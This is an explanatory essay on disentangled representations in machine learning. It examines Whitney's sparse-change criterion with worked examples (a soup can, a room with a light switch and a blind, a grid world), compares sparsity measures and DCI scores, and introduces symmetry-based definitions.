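# Disentangled representations: sparse change, the light-switch example, and the case for interpretability and reuse

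## What a representation is and what makes one disentangled

In machine learning, a representation, or code, is the list of numbers a model uses to describe an input such as a photograph, a sound or a sentence. Each number is called a coordinate, though many papers say dimension, latent or unit. The same photograph has many possible codes, and some are much easier to work with. Roughly, a representation is disentangled when the separate things that can vary in the data, such as an object's position or the brightness of a room, correspond to separate coordinates. In an entangled representation, each coordinate mixes several of them.

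The idea belongs to representation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns its own features from data instead of being given them by an engineer. In their survey *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) suggest that learning algorithms succeed or fail largely because representations differ in how much they hide the factors behind the data. Whitney's MIT master's thesis, *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016), argues that entanglement makes the representations inside neural networks hard to interpret and reuse.

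A greyscale photograph of a soup can lying on its side on a kitchen table is a representation of the scene. At 100 by 100 pixels, it has 10,000 coordinates, one brightness value per pixel. A much shorter representation would have three coordinates: how far along the table the can lies, which part of the label faces the camera, and how bright the daylight is. These are factors of variation, properties of the world that can differ from one photograph to the next. A transformation is a change that takes one photograph to another, such as somebody sliding the can to the left or pushing it so that it rolls, or a cloud passing.

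A camera doesn't output the three-number list, so a model has to compute it. An encoder network turns a photograph x into a code r(x), and a decoder network g turns the code back into an image. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input. Training adjusts both networks to make L(x, g(r(x))) small, summed over the examples, where L measures the discrepancy between the original and the reconstruction, commonly as the squared difference pixel by pixel. The classic way to stop the networks from simply copying the image through is to give the code fewer coordinates than the image has pixels.

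Good reconstruction does not determine what the coordinates mean. If one encoder outputs the can's position and its label angle, another could output their sum and difference. A suitable decoder could undo this mixing and reconstruct the image just as accurately, so disentanglement needs a criterion separate from reconstruction.

### From a remark about the world to a definition of a code

One influential criterion grew out of a remark in the 2013 survey by Bengio and colleagues. They observe that different explanatory factors tend to change independently of each other, and that "only a few at a time tend to change" from one real-world input to the next. For example, the can may move between two frames of a video while its label and the lighting stay the same. This observation is about factors in the world, not the coordinates of a representation, so its truth doesn't depend on any encoder.

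Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) trained a network on pictures of faces and, in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, restated the remark as a definition. They credit Bengio and colleagues with proposing that a disentangled representation is one whose changes are "sparse over real-world transformations", meaning that changing a few latents at a time should be enough to represent the sequences that are likely to happen. This definition is about latents in the code rather than factors in the world.

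In the thesis, Whitney calls a representation disentangled for a particular dataset if it is "sparse over the transformations present in that data", again citing the survey. For example, flipping a light switch changes one number in a good code but every pixel of the raw image. The definition now refers to the dataset and no longer says "real-world", a change that matters a good deal.

The survey contains no such definition. The closest it comes is in a passage on features that change slowly over time, where Bengio and colleagues suggest training with a penalty on the absolute change in each feature from one moment to the next, on the assumption that most of the time the change should be exactly zero. They offer this as one of several ways to build temporal coherence into a learning algorithm, not as a test of whether a code is disentangled. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013)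 gives a different definition, in which the underlying factors should be predictable from the code by a simple transformation, such as a linear one, and ideally from only a few of the code's elements.

The step from the remark to the definition is still reasonable. If the world changes in few factors at a time and each factor has its own coordinate, then few coordinates change. The converse doesn't follow, because few coordinates may change even in a code where some factors don't have their own coordinate.

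### Counting the coordinates that change

For video, Whitney puts the criterion in words: over a set of videos, the expected number of dimensions that change between one frame and the next should be small. To write it as a formula, let rᵢ(x) be the i-th coordinate of the code, and let P be a distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which each transformation turns up as often as it does in the data. Then

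C(r, P) = E [ number of coordinates i for which rᵢ(x) ≠ rᵢ(x′) ], with (x, x′) drawn from P.

The lower the number, the sparser the change.

The distribution P is part of the definition, and the soup can shows how much hangs on it. Compare two codes. The plain code lists position p, label angle θ and brightness. The slip code keeps position and brightness but replaces the label angle with s = p − Rθ, where R is the can's radius. When the can rolls without slipping, p and Rθ grow in step and s stays put (whole turns aside). When somebody slides the can, s changes. Both codes carry the same information, since anyone who has p and s can work out θ. Now suppose that a share q of the pairs in the dataset are rolls and the rest are slides. A roll changes two coordinates of the plain code and one of the slip code, and a slide does the reverse, so the averages are

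plain code: 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

slip code: q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q

If nine pairs in ten are rolls, the slip code does better, averaging 1.1 changes per pair against the plain code's 1.9. If nine in ten are slides, the averages are swapped. The encoders are the same in both cases, and the two datasets could even contain the same photographs, paired differently.

The definition does not consider whether a property has a name, though most people would call the plain code the disentangled one because they would name position and label angle. Whitney adds that a maximally disentangled code will separate two causes of change if they are distinguishable and do not always happen together. In a film where the can only ever rolls, position and label angle always change together, so that condition gives no reason to separate them. Bengio is close to this view when he asks what the underlying factors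 are. He suggests that one answer is the things one could control separately. He also suggests that sequences of real data reveal these factors, because only a small proportion of them typically change from one step to the next.

In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) extracted more than 300,000 transitions of object outlines from YouTube videos and driving footage, and measured how each object's horizontal position, vertical position and area changed. Most changes were small, with occasional large jumps. They fitted curves of the form exp(−c|Δ|^α) to these changes, where Δ is the change and a smaller α means a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. A bell curve has α = 2, and the best fit to the videos had α around 0.5.

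This is good evidence for one part of the remark by Bengio and colleagues, that each individual factor hardly changes most of the time. The evidence for the "few at a time" part is weaker. Klindt and colleagues also found complex dependencies between the factors, since motion typically affects both an object's position and its apparent size. And three measured properties are too few to show how many of a scene's factors change at once.

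Read literally, the formula also counts a change of a thousandth the same as a move from one end of the table to the other, and camera noise alone will change a trained network's outputs by that much. Anyone who applies the count to a real network has to choose a tolerance or else penalise the size of the changes, and then the choice of penalty matters. Suppose one code registers an event by moving a single coordinate by 5, and another by moving two coordinates, by 3 and by 4. The count is 1 for the first code and 2 for the second, and the absolute changes add up to 5 and 7, but the squared changes add up to 25 for both. Slow feature analysis, an older method that looks for features that change slowly, uses squared changes and so scores the two codes equally. Because a code can be slow by this measure while every coordinate drifts at once, the absolute penalty in the survey is closer to measuring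 sparse change.

### Sparse change, sparse activation and factorisation

The word "sparse" has an older, different meaning in this field. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow hypothesised that sensory neurons encode an accurate picture of the world with as few active neurons as possible at any time. According to *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, a paper on models of the visual cortex, Olshausen and Field turned that hypothesis into a learning rule. Their model had to reconstruct natural images while keeping few units active, and it developed units resembling the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, each tuned to a particular orientation in a small region. They published the result in 1996 as *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*.

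Sparse coding, as the method is known, finds the code h for an image x by minimising

‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here W is a dictionary of image patterns, one for each coordinate, and the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term sums the absolute values in the code, weighted by λ, and drives most of them to exactly zero. This produces sparse activation, meaning that few coordinates are non-zero for any one input. (Neuroscientists distinguish this "population sparseness" from "lifetime sparseness", in which each neuron responds to few stimuli, as *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* explains.) Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to examine language models, also have sparse activation.

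The formula for sparse coding involves only one image at a time, so it doesn't directly limit how many coordinates a transformation changes. But if no image has more than k non-zero coordinates, a transformation can change at most 2k, because at worst k coordinates switch off and k others switch on. In a code with 10,000 coordinates, that may be a small fraction, but nudging a can could still change a hundred of them.

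Factorisation is a different requirement, under which each factor has its own coordinate or group of coordinates and keeps it in every context. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) describes the common intuition as a one-to-one correspondence between coordinates and natural factors of variation. The survey *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) lists two properties that researchers want: modularity, where each coordinate encodes at most one factor, and informativeness, where the whole code captures all of them. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) also starts from transformations but arrives at a stricter condition than a low count.

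A code can have sparse change without being factorised. For example, we could number every distinct photograph in the dataset and use that number as the code. No transformation can change more than one coordinate because there is only one, but that coordinate mixes all the factors. A subtler example is a code whose first coordinate holds the can's position by day and its label angle by night, and whose second coordinate does the reverse. Sliding the can or turning it on the spot changes only one coordinate. Multiple coordinates change together only at dusk and dawn, which are rare, but the first coordinate can't be interpreted without knowing whether it is day or night.

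For the soup can, with made-up but plausible numbers for the edge detectors, the properties come apart like this:

| Code | Non-zero coordinates for one photograph | Coordinates that a slide changes | Factorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, label angle, brightness | usually 3 of 3 | 1 | yes |
| Edge detectors | 50 of 10,000 | up to 100 | no |
| Serial number of the photograph | 1 of 1 | 1 | no |
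| One cell for each combination of position, angle and brightness | 1 of very many | 2 | no |

People understandably confuse sparse activation with sparse change. In their survey's entry on sparsity, Bengio and colleagues start from the idea that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any given observation. They then give two ways to express this in a code. The features can often be zero, which is sparse activation, or most of them can be insensitive to small variations in the input, which is close to sparse change.

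There is at least one further place to put the sparsity. Song, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning from Sparse Transformation Analysis*, trace a line from sparse coding through slow feature analysis to models of sparse transitions, and then build a model in which the code z moves from one step to the next by

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + Σₖ gₖ vₖ(z)

Each vₖ is a learned pattern of movement through the space of codes, and few of the weights gₖ are non-zero at any step. A single pattern, such as a rotation, may change many coordinates at once. A transformation can therefore be simple by Song and colleagues' standard, because it uses few patterns, and still score badly on Whitney's count of changed coordinates.

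Even a properly factorised code need not score 1 for each factor that changes. Bengio and colleagues point out that some factors need a group of numbers that tend to change together, such as the three coordinates of an object's position in space. Trained networks are seldom disentangled in any of these senses. Bengio describes a model of Amazon customer reviews in which some units specialised in the type of product and others in whether the comment was positive or negative. The separation was never perfect, so the researchers measured how sensitive each unit was to each factor.

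### Disentangling keeps information, invariance discards it

An encoder that gives the same answer for every photograph has an expected change of exactly zero, the best score there is, and it is useless. More generally, whenever an encoder drops a factor, transformations of that factor stop adding to the count. A low count is therefore worth something only among codes that keep the information, for example codes from which a decoder can rebuild the image. Whitney guards against the empty code by listing disentanglement as one of five desiderata. Another is that a representation should be "performant", meaning that it contains the information a task needs. (The serial number falls foul of a different item on the list, that people should find the code easy to understand.)

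Deliberately dropping factors is called invariance, and it is a legitimate aim. An invariant feature is less sensitive to variations that are uninformative for the task. Convolutional networks, the standard networks for images before the current generation, get some of their invariance from pooling. A pooling unit takes the largest value, or the sum, from copies of one detector at neighbouring places, so its output is the same wherever in that neighbourhood the pattern sits. Bengio and colleagues report that pooling seems to contribute significantly to accuracy in classifying objects. A program that only has to tell tomato soup from chicken soup, for example, doesn't need the can's exact position.

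A robot hand that has to pick up the can needs exactly the information that the pooling discarded. Bengio and colleagues base their case for disentangling on situations like this, because designers often can't know in advance which variations will matter, and the same learned features may be used for several tasks that depend on different information. Designers also have little control over what pooling discards, and the data cannot be accurately recovered from the pooled values alone. Bengio and colleagues considered using many overlapping pools to limit the loss, but saw no obvious learning principle that would make the features invariant while keeping as much information as possible.

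They advise disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. If the code has to shrink, they would first prune the directions of variation that are least represented in the training data. This is a sensible default, but a rare variation can be important. A swollen can, for example, is unusual and well worth noticing.

For a single coordinate, the two aims coincide. In a factorised code, the position coordinate is invariant to the label and the daylight, and the label coordinate is invariant to position, yet the code still contains all three. Someone who later wants an invariant code for recognising soup can delete the position coordinate, but no one can recover position from the pooled code.

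## The light-switch example worked through

Whitney's example is a light switch in a dataset of indoor videos. Flipping the switch changes every pixel of the raw image but only one coordinate of a good code. A room may also get sunlight, and Whitney argues that representing sunlight and electric light separately is sparser because they change independently.

He then makes a much bigger claim, that the most disentangled representation possible for some data is a graphical model of the "true" process behind the data. A graphical model is a set of variables and the direct dependencies between them. For videos of a furnished room, the variables might be the pose of each object, the way each surface reflects light, and the light sources. Dragging a chair across the floor changes only the chair's pose. When the lighting changes, the variables for the objects stay the same, and a renderer can compute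 their new appearance from the new lighting.

Whitney gives no figures for any of this. The figures that follow are made up for an imaginary room to test his argument.

### A room with eighty states

A fixed camera takes greyscale pictures, 64 by 64 pixels, of a room with a lamp, a blind and a ball. The switch s is 0 or 1, the blind b has four settings from 0 (closed) to 3 (fully open), and the ball lies in one of ten places, p = 0 to 9. That makes 2 × 4 × 10 = 80 states. The brightness of a pixel is the reflectance of the surface it shows, a number between 0 and 1, times the light level

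L = 20 + 40s + 10b

The 20 is constant background light, perhaps from under the door, which keeps the ball visible when the lamp is off and the blind is closed. Every surface reflects some light, and the eight combinations of switch and blind give eight different light levels, from 20 to 90, so no two states produce the same picture.

Exactly one factor changes between one picture and the next. It is the switch 20% of the time, the blind 10% and the ball 70%, and the new setting is equally likely to be any of the others. A change of light alters all 4,096 pixels. The ball covers 25 pixels and its ten places don't overlap, so a move alters 50 pixels, 25 where the ball was and 25 where it is now. The average number of changes is then

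pixels: 0.3 × 4,096 + 0.7 × 50 ≈ 1,264

code (s, b, p): 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1

So Whitney is right about pixels, by a factor of more than a thousand. But nearly all of the difference comes from the light. A light change is dense in pixels, while a move of the ball touches only 1.2% of them, which is fairly sparse. If nobody ever touched the switch or the blind, the pixels of the same room would average 50. The light switch is close to the worst everyday case for pixels, which makes it a vivid example and a poor guide to the typical gap. (Fifty is also a bit low for a real ball. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the shadows of objects fall on each other in complex patterns, and a rolling ball takes its shadow along.)

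Engineers who build motion detectors for security cameras have the same trouble with light switches. The simplest detector looks for large pixel changes between frames, and *Real-Time Motion Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Mignacca, Brugiapaglia and Bramburger, 2024) notes that abrupt changes in illumination disrupt it. The Wallflower dataset, a public set of test videos for such detectors, includes a video of a computer lab in which one person turns the light off and leaves, and another comes in and turns it on.

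The dataset shares its name with the surveillance system that Toyama, Krumm and colleagues describe in *Wallflower*. One component of the system predicts the background at each pixel, and another works on the whole frame. When the whole image changes suddenly, the frame-level component swaps in a better approximation of the background. In effect, the system tracks the lighting separately from the pixels, much as a code with a light coordinate does. It handled more of the difficult situations than the eight algorithms they compared it with, but the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the frame-level component.

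### Codes that defeat the count

The sparse-change definition rules out pixels more easily than it rules out codes that change in few coordinates but that nobody would call disentangled.

| Code for the room | Coordinates | Average number that change | Keeps all the information? | Own coordinate for each factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 4,096 | 1,264 | yes | no |
| Switch, blind, ball | 3 | 1 | yes | yes |
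| A constant | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| One coordinate for each state | 80 | 2 | yes | no |
| Switch and blind rotated by 45 degrees, ball | 3 | 1.3 | yes | no |
| The single number 40s + 10b + p | 1 | 1 | yes | no |

The constant code scores best, although it is useless. Slow feature analysis faces the same problem. According to *Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics* (2014), constant features are perfectly slow, and one of the main differences between methods is how they avoid them. Slow feature analysis uses constraints, which *Incremental Slow Feature Analysis* (2011) sets out. Each feature must have mean 0 and variance 1 over time, which rules out constants, and the features must be uncorrelated with each other, so that the method doesn't find the same one twice.

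In the code with one coordinate for each state, the coordinate for the current state is 1 and the other 79 are 0. Any change of state turns one coordinate off and another on, so exactly 2 coordinates change, even if the switch, the blind and the ball all change at once, which would change 3 coordinates in the code (s, b, p). The drawback of such a "one-hot" code is its size. Bengio and colleagues compare one-hot codes with codes whose coordinates vary separately, and observe that the number of situations a one-hot code can distinguish grows only in proportion to its size. Adding ten two-way switches to the room would increase the one-hot code from 80 coordinates to 81,920, and the code (s, b, p) from 3 to 13.

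The rotated code replaces switch and blind with

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

and leaves the ball alone. Anyone who has u and v can get s and b back. Flipping the switch now changes both u and v, and so does moving the blind, which gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The count does detect the mixing, but the penalty is small because the ball accounts for most of the changes. If the light changed in only one pair of pictures in a hundred, the penalty would fall to 0.01. A trained network could easily end up with a worse score than that for reasons that have nothing to do with mixing, so the count is a weak test for entanglement among factors that seldom change.

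The last code represents the whole state as one number, n = 40s + 10b + p, which runs from 0 to 79 and has a different value for each state. For example, n = 57 means that the lamp is on (57 is at least 40), the blind is at 1 and the ball is in place 7. Every change of state alters the code's only coordinate, so the average number of coordinates changed is 1, the same as for the code that most people would call disentangled.

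The tie does not depend on the percentages. If a code distinguishes all 80 states, any change of state must alter at least one coordinate, so the code cannot average less than 1. The packed number always averages exactly 1, whereas the code (s, b, p) does so only when one factor changes at a time. If somebody occasionally picks up the ball and turns off the lamp on the way out, more than one factor changes at once, and the packed number has the lower average.

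Not all of Whitney's other desiderata favor the separate factors. He wants a code to be compact, meaning that it uses few bits, but the two codes tie again here. The packed number needs 7 bits, and the separate factors need 1, 2 and 4, which also add up to 7. He also wants a code to be easy to understand, and the packed number is not, like any serial number, although he gives examples of disentangled codes that are hard to read too.

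Whitney says the definition implies that a disentangled code "factorizes some latent cause or causes of variation", but the packed number shows that this doesn't follow from sparse change alone. A code also has to keep the information, which excludes the constant code, and give each factor its own coordinate, which excludes the other awkward codes. Later work found mathematical conditions that rule out degenerate codes, but counting changes doesn't impose any of them.

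### Putting the count into a network

No one would build the packed number on purpose, but a training procedure could arrive at such a code by itself if nothing in its objective prevented it. Whitney, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Visual Concepts with Continuation Learning*, trained a network with such an objective.

An encoder turns two consecutive frames into two codes, and a gating head picks one coordinate. The decoder has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame's code, with only that coordinate replaced by its value from the later frame's code. Early in training, the gating head uses a weighted blend of all the coordinates. A schedule then sharpens the weights, with some noise added, until a single coordinate has all the weight.

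A network like this can't give every frame the same code, because it could not then reconstruct the later frame. In the imaginary room, allowing only one coordinate to change would also rule out the pixels, the code with one coordinate for each state and the rotated code. But packing the room's whole state into a single coordinate would still satisfy both the reconstruction requirement and the one-coordinate limit.

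Whitney and colleagues trained the network on pairs of computer-generated face pictures that differed in only one of three factors: the direction of the light, the elevation of the face or its azimuth (the angle to the left or right). A separate unit came to control each factor. For frames from the video game Breakout, they allowed three coordinates to change, and one unit came to control the paddle and another the number of lives in the score bar. The training separated the factors further than the objective required, probably because packing makes the decoder's task harder to learn. As n runs from 0 to 79 in the imaginary room, the ball has to cross the room eight times, and neural networks learn such jagged functions less readily than smooth ones. However, the evidence is a handful of example images without a score, and the unit for azimuth didn't turn the face smoothly.

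### Scoring information and separation directly

A more direct approach is to score the missing requirements separately. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extended a framework that does this. It trains a second model, a probe, to predict the true factors from the code, and measures how much each coordinate contributes to the prediction of each factor. Informativeness is the accuracy of the best probe. The disentanglement score of coordinate i is

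Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the coordinate's importance that goes to factor j, and K is the number of factors. A coordinate that serves one factor scores 1, and a coordinate that serves all of them equally scores 0. The overall score D is an average that gives important coordinates more weight. A matching score, completeness, runs in the other direction and equals 1 when each factor depends on a single coordinate.

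In the imaginary room, the constant code fails on informativeness, while the code (s, b, p) gets full marks on every measure. The packed number has a completeness of 1, since each factor depends on a single coordinate, but its D is 0, because that coordinate is equally important for all three factors. In the rotated code, u and v each divide their importance evenly between the switch and the blind, so each scores 1 − log₃ 2 ≈ 0.37. The ball's coordinate scores 1, which brings the average to 0.58. Eastwood and colleagues give a more extreme example in which every coordinate mixes all the factors equally. D is 0 for that code, even though a linear probe can recover every factor from it.

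Their new score, explicitness, measures how complex a probe must be to use the information. One such probe is a decision tree, which asks a chain of yes-or-no questions. Finding the ball from its own coordinate takes at most four questions of the form "is p at least 5?". Finding it from the packed number takes up to seven, because neighbouring values of n always put the ball in different places. The lamp is equally easy to read from either code, since the packed number requires only one question, "is n at least 40?". Packing therefore makes the ball harder to read but not the lamp, a difference that counting changes does not measure.

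The scores of Eastwood and colleagues require the true value of every factor for every picture, whereas Whitney's count needs only a video. Getting those values usually means using a synthetic dataset, and somebody has to decide what the factors are. If that person listed u, v and p as the true factors, the rotated code would get full marks and the code (s, b, p) would score 0.58.

### Two lights

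With the blind standing in for sunlight, the room can test the claim that two lights are sparser apart. There are at least three ways to code them, each with a separate coordinate for the ball:

| Code for the two lights | Average number of changes, ball included |
|---|---|
| Separate coordinates, s and b | 1 |
| Two mixed coordinates, u and v | 1.3 |
| One coordinate, 4s + b | 1 |

Separate coordinates are sparser than mixed ones, which is probably the comparison Whitney had in mind. But a single coordinate for both lights is at least as sparse as separate ones. Suppose that in a share c of the pairs somebody opens the blind and turns off the lamp together, as people do in the morning, and that only one factor changes in the rest. An average of 1 + c coordinates then change per pair if the lights have separate coordinates, and only 1 if they share a single coordinate.

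So when the lights change independently, separate coordinates only tie with other choices for sparsest. The reason to separate the lights must come from the second requirement, that each factor should have its own coordinate. The single coordinate fails this requirement, with a D of 0.58 once the ball is included.

The room also shows why Whitney expects a code to separate only distinguishable causes. Suppose the lamp added 20 to the light level instead of 40. Turning it on with the blind closed would then give a level of 40, the same as with the lamp off and the blind at 2. The two pictures would be identical, and no encoder that receives one picture at a time could separate the lights. In a real room, the two lights can usually be told apart because the window lights one side of the furniture and the ceiling lamp lights the top.

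What about the graphical model of the true process? In the room, the switch controls the lamp, and the lamp and the blind together determine the light level. A code that listed the value of every variable in this process would have five coordinates: switch, lamp, light level, blind and ball. Flipping the switch would change three of them, moving the blind two and moving the ball one, so the average would be

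0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.5

That is worse than the rotated code, and a more detailed account of the true process, with the current in the wire and the heat of the bulb, would be worse still. Whitney's description of the furnished room avoids the problem because it leaves the appearance of the objects out of the code and has the renderer recalculate it. In general, his claim can hold only for a code that lists the causes and omits whatever follows from them, and even that code can do no better than tie with the packed number. The real advantage of such a code is that a graphical model keeps the causes separate by construction, giving each its own variable.

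### Counting when the camera is noisy

All of these counts assume a camera without noise. If the camera adds a little noise to each picture and records brightness finely enough, all 4,096 pixels differ between any two pictures, even two of the same state. An encoder passes some of the noise on, so every coordinate of its code changes every time. An exact count of changes then equals the number of coordinates in the code, which is three for (s, b, p), 80 for the code with one coordinate for each state, and one for the packed number.

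In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) call the exact count completely inappropriate when there is noise. The usual fix is to count only changes above some threshold, but they object to this too, because the result depends so heavily on the threshold. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) also warns that a reasonable threshold may be hard to choose.

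In the room, it is hard to set a threshold that excludes noise but keeps real changes. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grey level. When the ball moves, a threshold of 3 grey levels lets through about 140 false changes, compared with 50 real ones. A threshold of 5 reduces the false changes to fewer than two. But opening the blind by one notch changes each pixel by 10 times the reflectance of the surface, so a threshold of 5 misses every surface with a reflectance below one half. If half of the room is that dark, the number of pixels counted as changed when the blind opens drops from 4,096 to about 2,048.

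A threshold on relative change avoids that problem. Event cameras have one built into the hardware. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a set amount. According to *Event-based Vision* (2019), a survey of these cameras, typical thresholds correspond to a 10% to 50% change in illumination. In the imaginary room the reflectance cancels out, so a change of light triggers either every pixel or none, and the same transformation can do either. With a threshold of 20% and the lamp off, opening the blind by a notch raises the light level from 20 to 30, 30 to 40 or 40 to 50, and all 4,096 pixels respond. With the lamp on, opening it by a notch raises the level from 60 to 70, 70 to 80 or 80 to 90, and no pixels respond.

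Daylight adds another difficulty because it changes gradually. If a sunrise raises the light level from 20 to 50 over an hour, a video at 30 frames per second spreads the change over 108,000 frames. No pixel changes by more than 0.0003 grey levels between consecutive frames, which is below any usable threshold, but the first and last frames differ everywhere. A thresholded count over consecutive frames therefore depends on the frame rate. Event cameras avoid this problem by comparing each pixel's current brightness with its brightness when it last signalled. At a threshold of 20%, each pixel would signal five times during the sunrise.

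The threshold problem also arises with real video. Mignacca and colleagues' detector fits a linear rule to each short run of frames and reports motion when a summary of how fast the patterns change jumps by more than a chosen fraction. The best thresholds they found for individual Wallflower videos ranged from 0.153 to 0.540. Even with the best threshold for each video, the detector raised 24 false alarms on the light-switch video and 15 on a video of a room that slowly grows light and then dark again, against one or two on three of the others. Mignacca and colleagues suggest that the lighting could explain this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a video of a person asleep at a desk, with no such pronounced changes of light, produced 16.

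Instead of counting changes, one can add up their absolute values, so that noise contributes only a little. But the sum depends on the units, so measuring every coordinate of a code in units ten times as large divides its score by ten and changes nothing else. Klindt and colleagues fix the scale in their model by assuming that every coordinate has variance 1. Hurley and Rickard prefer a measure that ignores overall scale. This is one of six properties they think a measure of sparsity should have, and of the fifteen measures they test, only the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, has all six. It is close to 1 when a few coordinates account for nearly all of the total and 0 when all have equal shares.

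Hurley and Rickard were writing about the coefficients of a single signal, but the index works for a list of changes too. Without noise, the imaginary room gives these averages:

| Code | Number of changes | Sum of absolute changes | The same sum, each coordinate at variance 1 | Gini index of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, blind, ball | 1 | 2.9 | 1.44 | 0.67 |
| Switch and blind rotated, ball | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.49 | 0.57 |
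| 40s + 10b + p | 1 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| One coordinate for each state | 2 | 2 | 18 | 0.98 |

Lower numbers are better in the first three columns, and higher numbers are better in the last. The code (s, b, p) scores better than the rotated code in every column, though only slightly in the third, so all four measures are somewhat useful for detecting this kind of mixing. But it never has the best score on its own. It ties with the packed number on the count, scores worse than the packed number when every coordinate has variance 1, and scores worse than the code with one coordinate for each state on the other two measures.

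The Gini index also rises when a code has more coordinates that never change. Hurley and Rickard regard this as a merit, but it is a serious drawback when comparing codes of different sizes. Adding 99 such coordinates to the packed number raises its index from 0 to 0.99. The raw pixels score at least 0.69, slightly above the code with one coordinate each for the switch, the blind and the ball.

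## An object on a grid: disentanglement defined by symmetry

Counting the coordinates that a transformation changes doesn't show whether it changes the same ones every time. The 2018 definition by Higgins and colleagues requires each kind of transformation to change only its own part of the code. They took the idea from physics, which studies objects through their symmetries, meaning transformations that change some properties and preserve others. For example, moving an apple from a table to a bag changes its location, but it is still an apple.

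### The light switch as a group

Mathematicians describe symmetries with groups. A group is a set of changes with four properties. Making one change after another is equivalent to making a single change in the set. Doing nothing counts as a change in the set. Every change has an inverse in the set that undoes it. And in a chain of three changes, combining the first two into one gives the same result as combining the last two.

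The smallest group that contains any real change has two members, which for a light switch are "flip" and "leave alone". Flipping twice leaves the switch as it was, so a flip is its own inverse. "Turn on" and "turn off" can't be members, because turning on a lamp leaves it on whether it was on or off before, and no single change could restore the earlier state in both cases.

### The grid world and the definition

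Higgins and colleagues use the example of a grid with one object on it. The object can move left, right, up or down by one cell, and it can change colour by one step around a circle of hues. If it steps off the right edge it reappears on the left, and off the top it reappears at the bottom. The group depends on this wrap-around, because at an ordinary right edge a step right would do nothing, and a step left would then not return the object to where it started.

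If the grid has ten columns and ten rows, and the object can be any of ten colours, there are 1,000 states. Any series of steps then amounts to some number of steps right, up and around the colours, each from 0 to 9. For example, seven steps right and then five more amount to two steps right, since ten steps bring the object back to its starting column. The horizontal moves, the vertical moves and the colour changes each form a group. The full group splits into these three subgroups because every transformation is exactly one combination of a horizontal move, a vertical move and a colour change, and their order doesn't matter. Mathematicians call such a split a direct product.

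Write r(w) for the code that an encoder gives to the picture of state w. The code is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation t of the world has a matching change of the code, and the matching changes combine in the same way as the transformations.
2. Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the matching change, so r(t·w) = t·r(w). This property is known as equivariance.
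3. The space of codes splits into three subspaces, one for each subgroup, and each subgroup acts on its own subspace and leaves the other two fixed:

(t₁, t₂, t₃)·(z₁, z₂, z₃) = (t₁·z₁, t₂·z₂, t₃·z₃)

A subspace may be one coordinate, several coordinates, or a slanted direction that runs across several.

The code (x, y, c), which lists the column, row and colour as numbers from 0 to 9, meets all three conditions. A step right adds 1 to x, or takes it from 9 back to 0, whatever the row and colour. The soup-can code that swaps position and label angle at nightfall fails the third condition, even though its count is low.

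### The linear version and the circle

Higgins and colleagues also define a stronger property, linear disentanglement, in which each transformation acts on its subspace as a fixed matrix. They expect an agent with such a code to learn the effects of its moves much more efficiently.

The code (x, y, c) is not linear. On a single coordinate, a matrix multiplies by a fixed real number a, and no number turns both 1 into 2 and 2 into 3. Relabeling the columns doesn't help. Ten steps right return the object to its starting column, so a¹⁰ = 1, and a must be 1 or −1. If a is 1, the coordinate never changes, and if a is −1, it only takes one value on odd columns and another on even ones.

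Two coordinates are enough. Place the columns around a circle like the hours on a clock, and record column x as

(cos 36°x, sin 36°x)

A step right is now a rotation by 36 degrees, which takes any pair (p, q) to (p cos 36° − q sin 36°, p sin 36° + q cos 36°). The column, the row and the colour each have their own circle, so the code has six coordinates. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) applies the same idea to world models, which are networks that predict the next state from the current state and a move. It represents each state as a list of points on circles and each move as a list of rotations.

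A light switch needs only one coordinate for a linear code, not a circle. If on is +1 and off is −1, a flip multiplies the coordinate by −1. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) studies the grid without colours and states as a theorem that a linear disentangled code with only two coordinates must be constant. The proof overlooks the possibility that a move multiplies a coordinate by −1, as the flip does, so the theorem fails for grids with an even number of columns. The paper's practical conclusion still holds, because two coordinates can't record every position linearly on a grid with more than two columns and rows.

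### Where symmetry and counting disagree

Suppose that each pair of pictures differs by one step, equally often a step across, a step up or down, or a step in colour. Several codes then compare like this:

| Code for the grid world | Coordinates | Average number that change | Disentangled by symmetry? | Does every step act as a matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, c | 3 | 1 | yes | no |
| Three circles | 6 | 1.8 | yes | yes |
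| x + y, x − y, c | 3 | 1.7 | yes | no |
| The single number 100x + 10y + c | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| One coordinate for each state | 1,000 | 2 | no | yes |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

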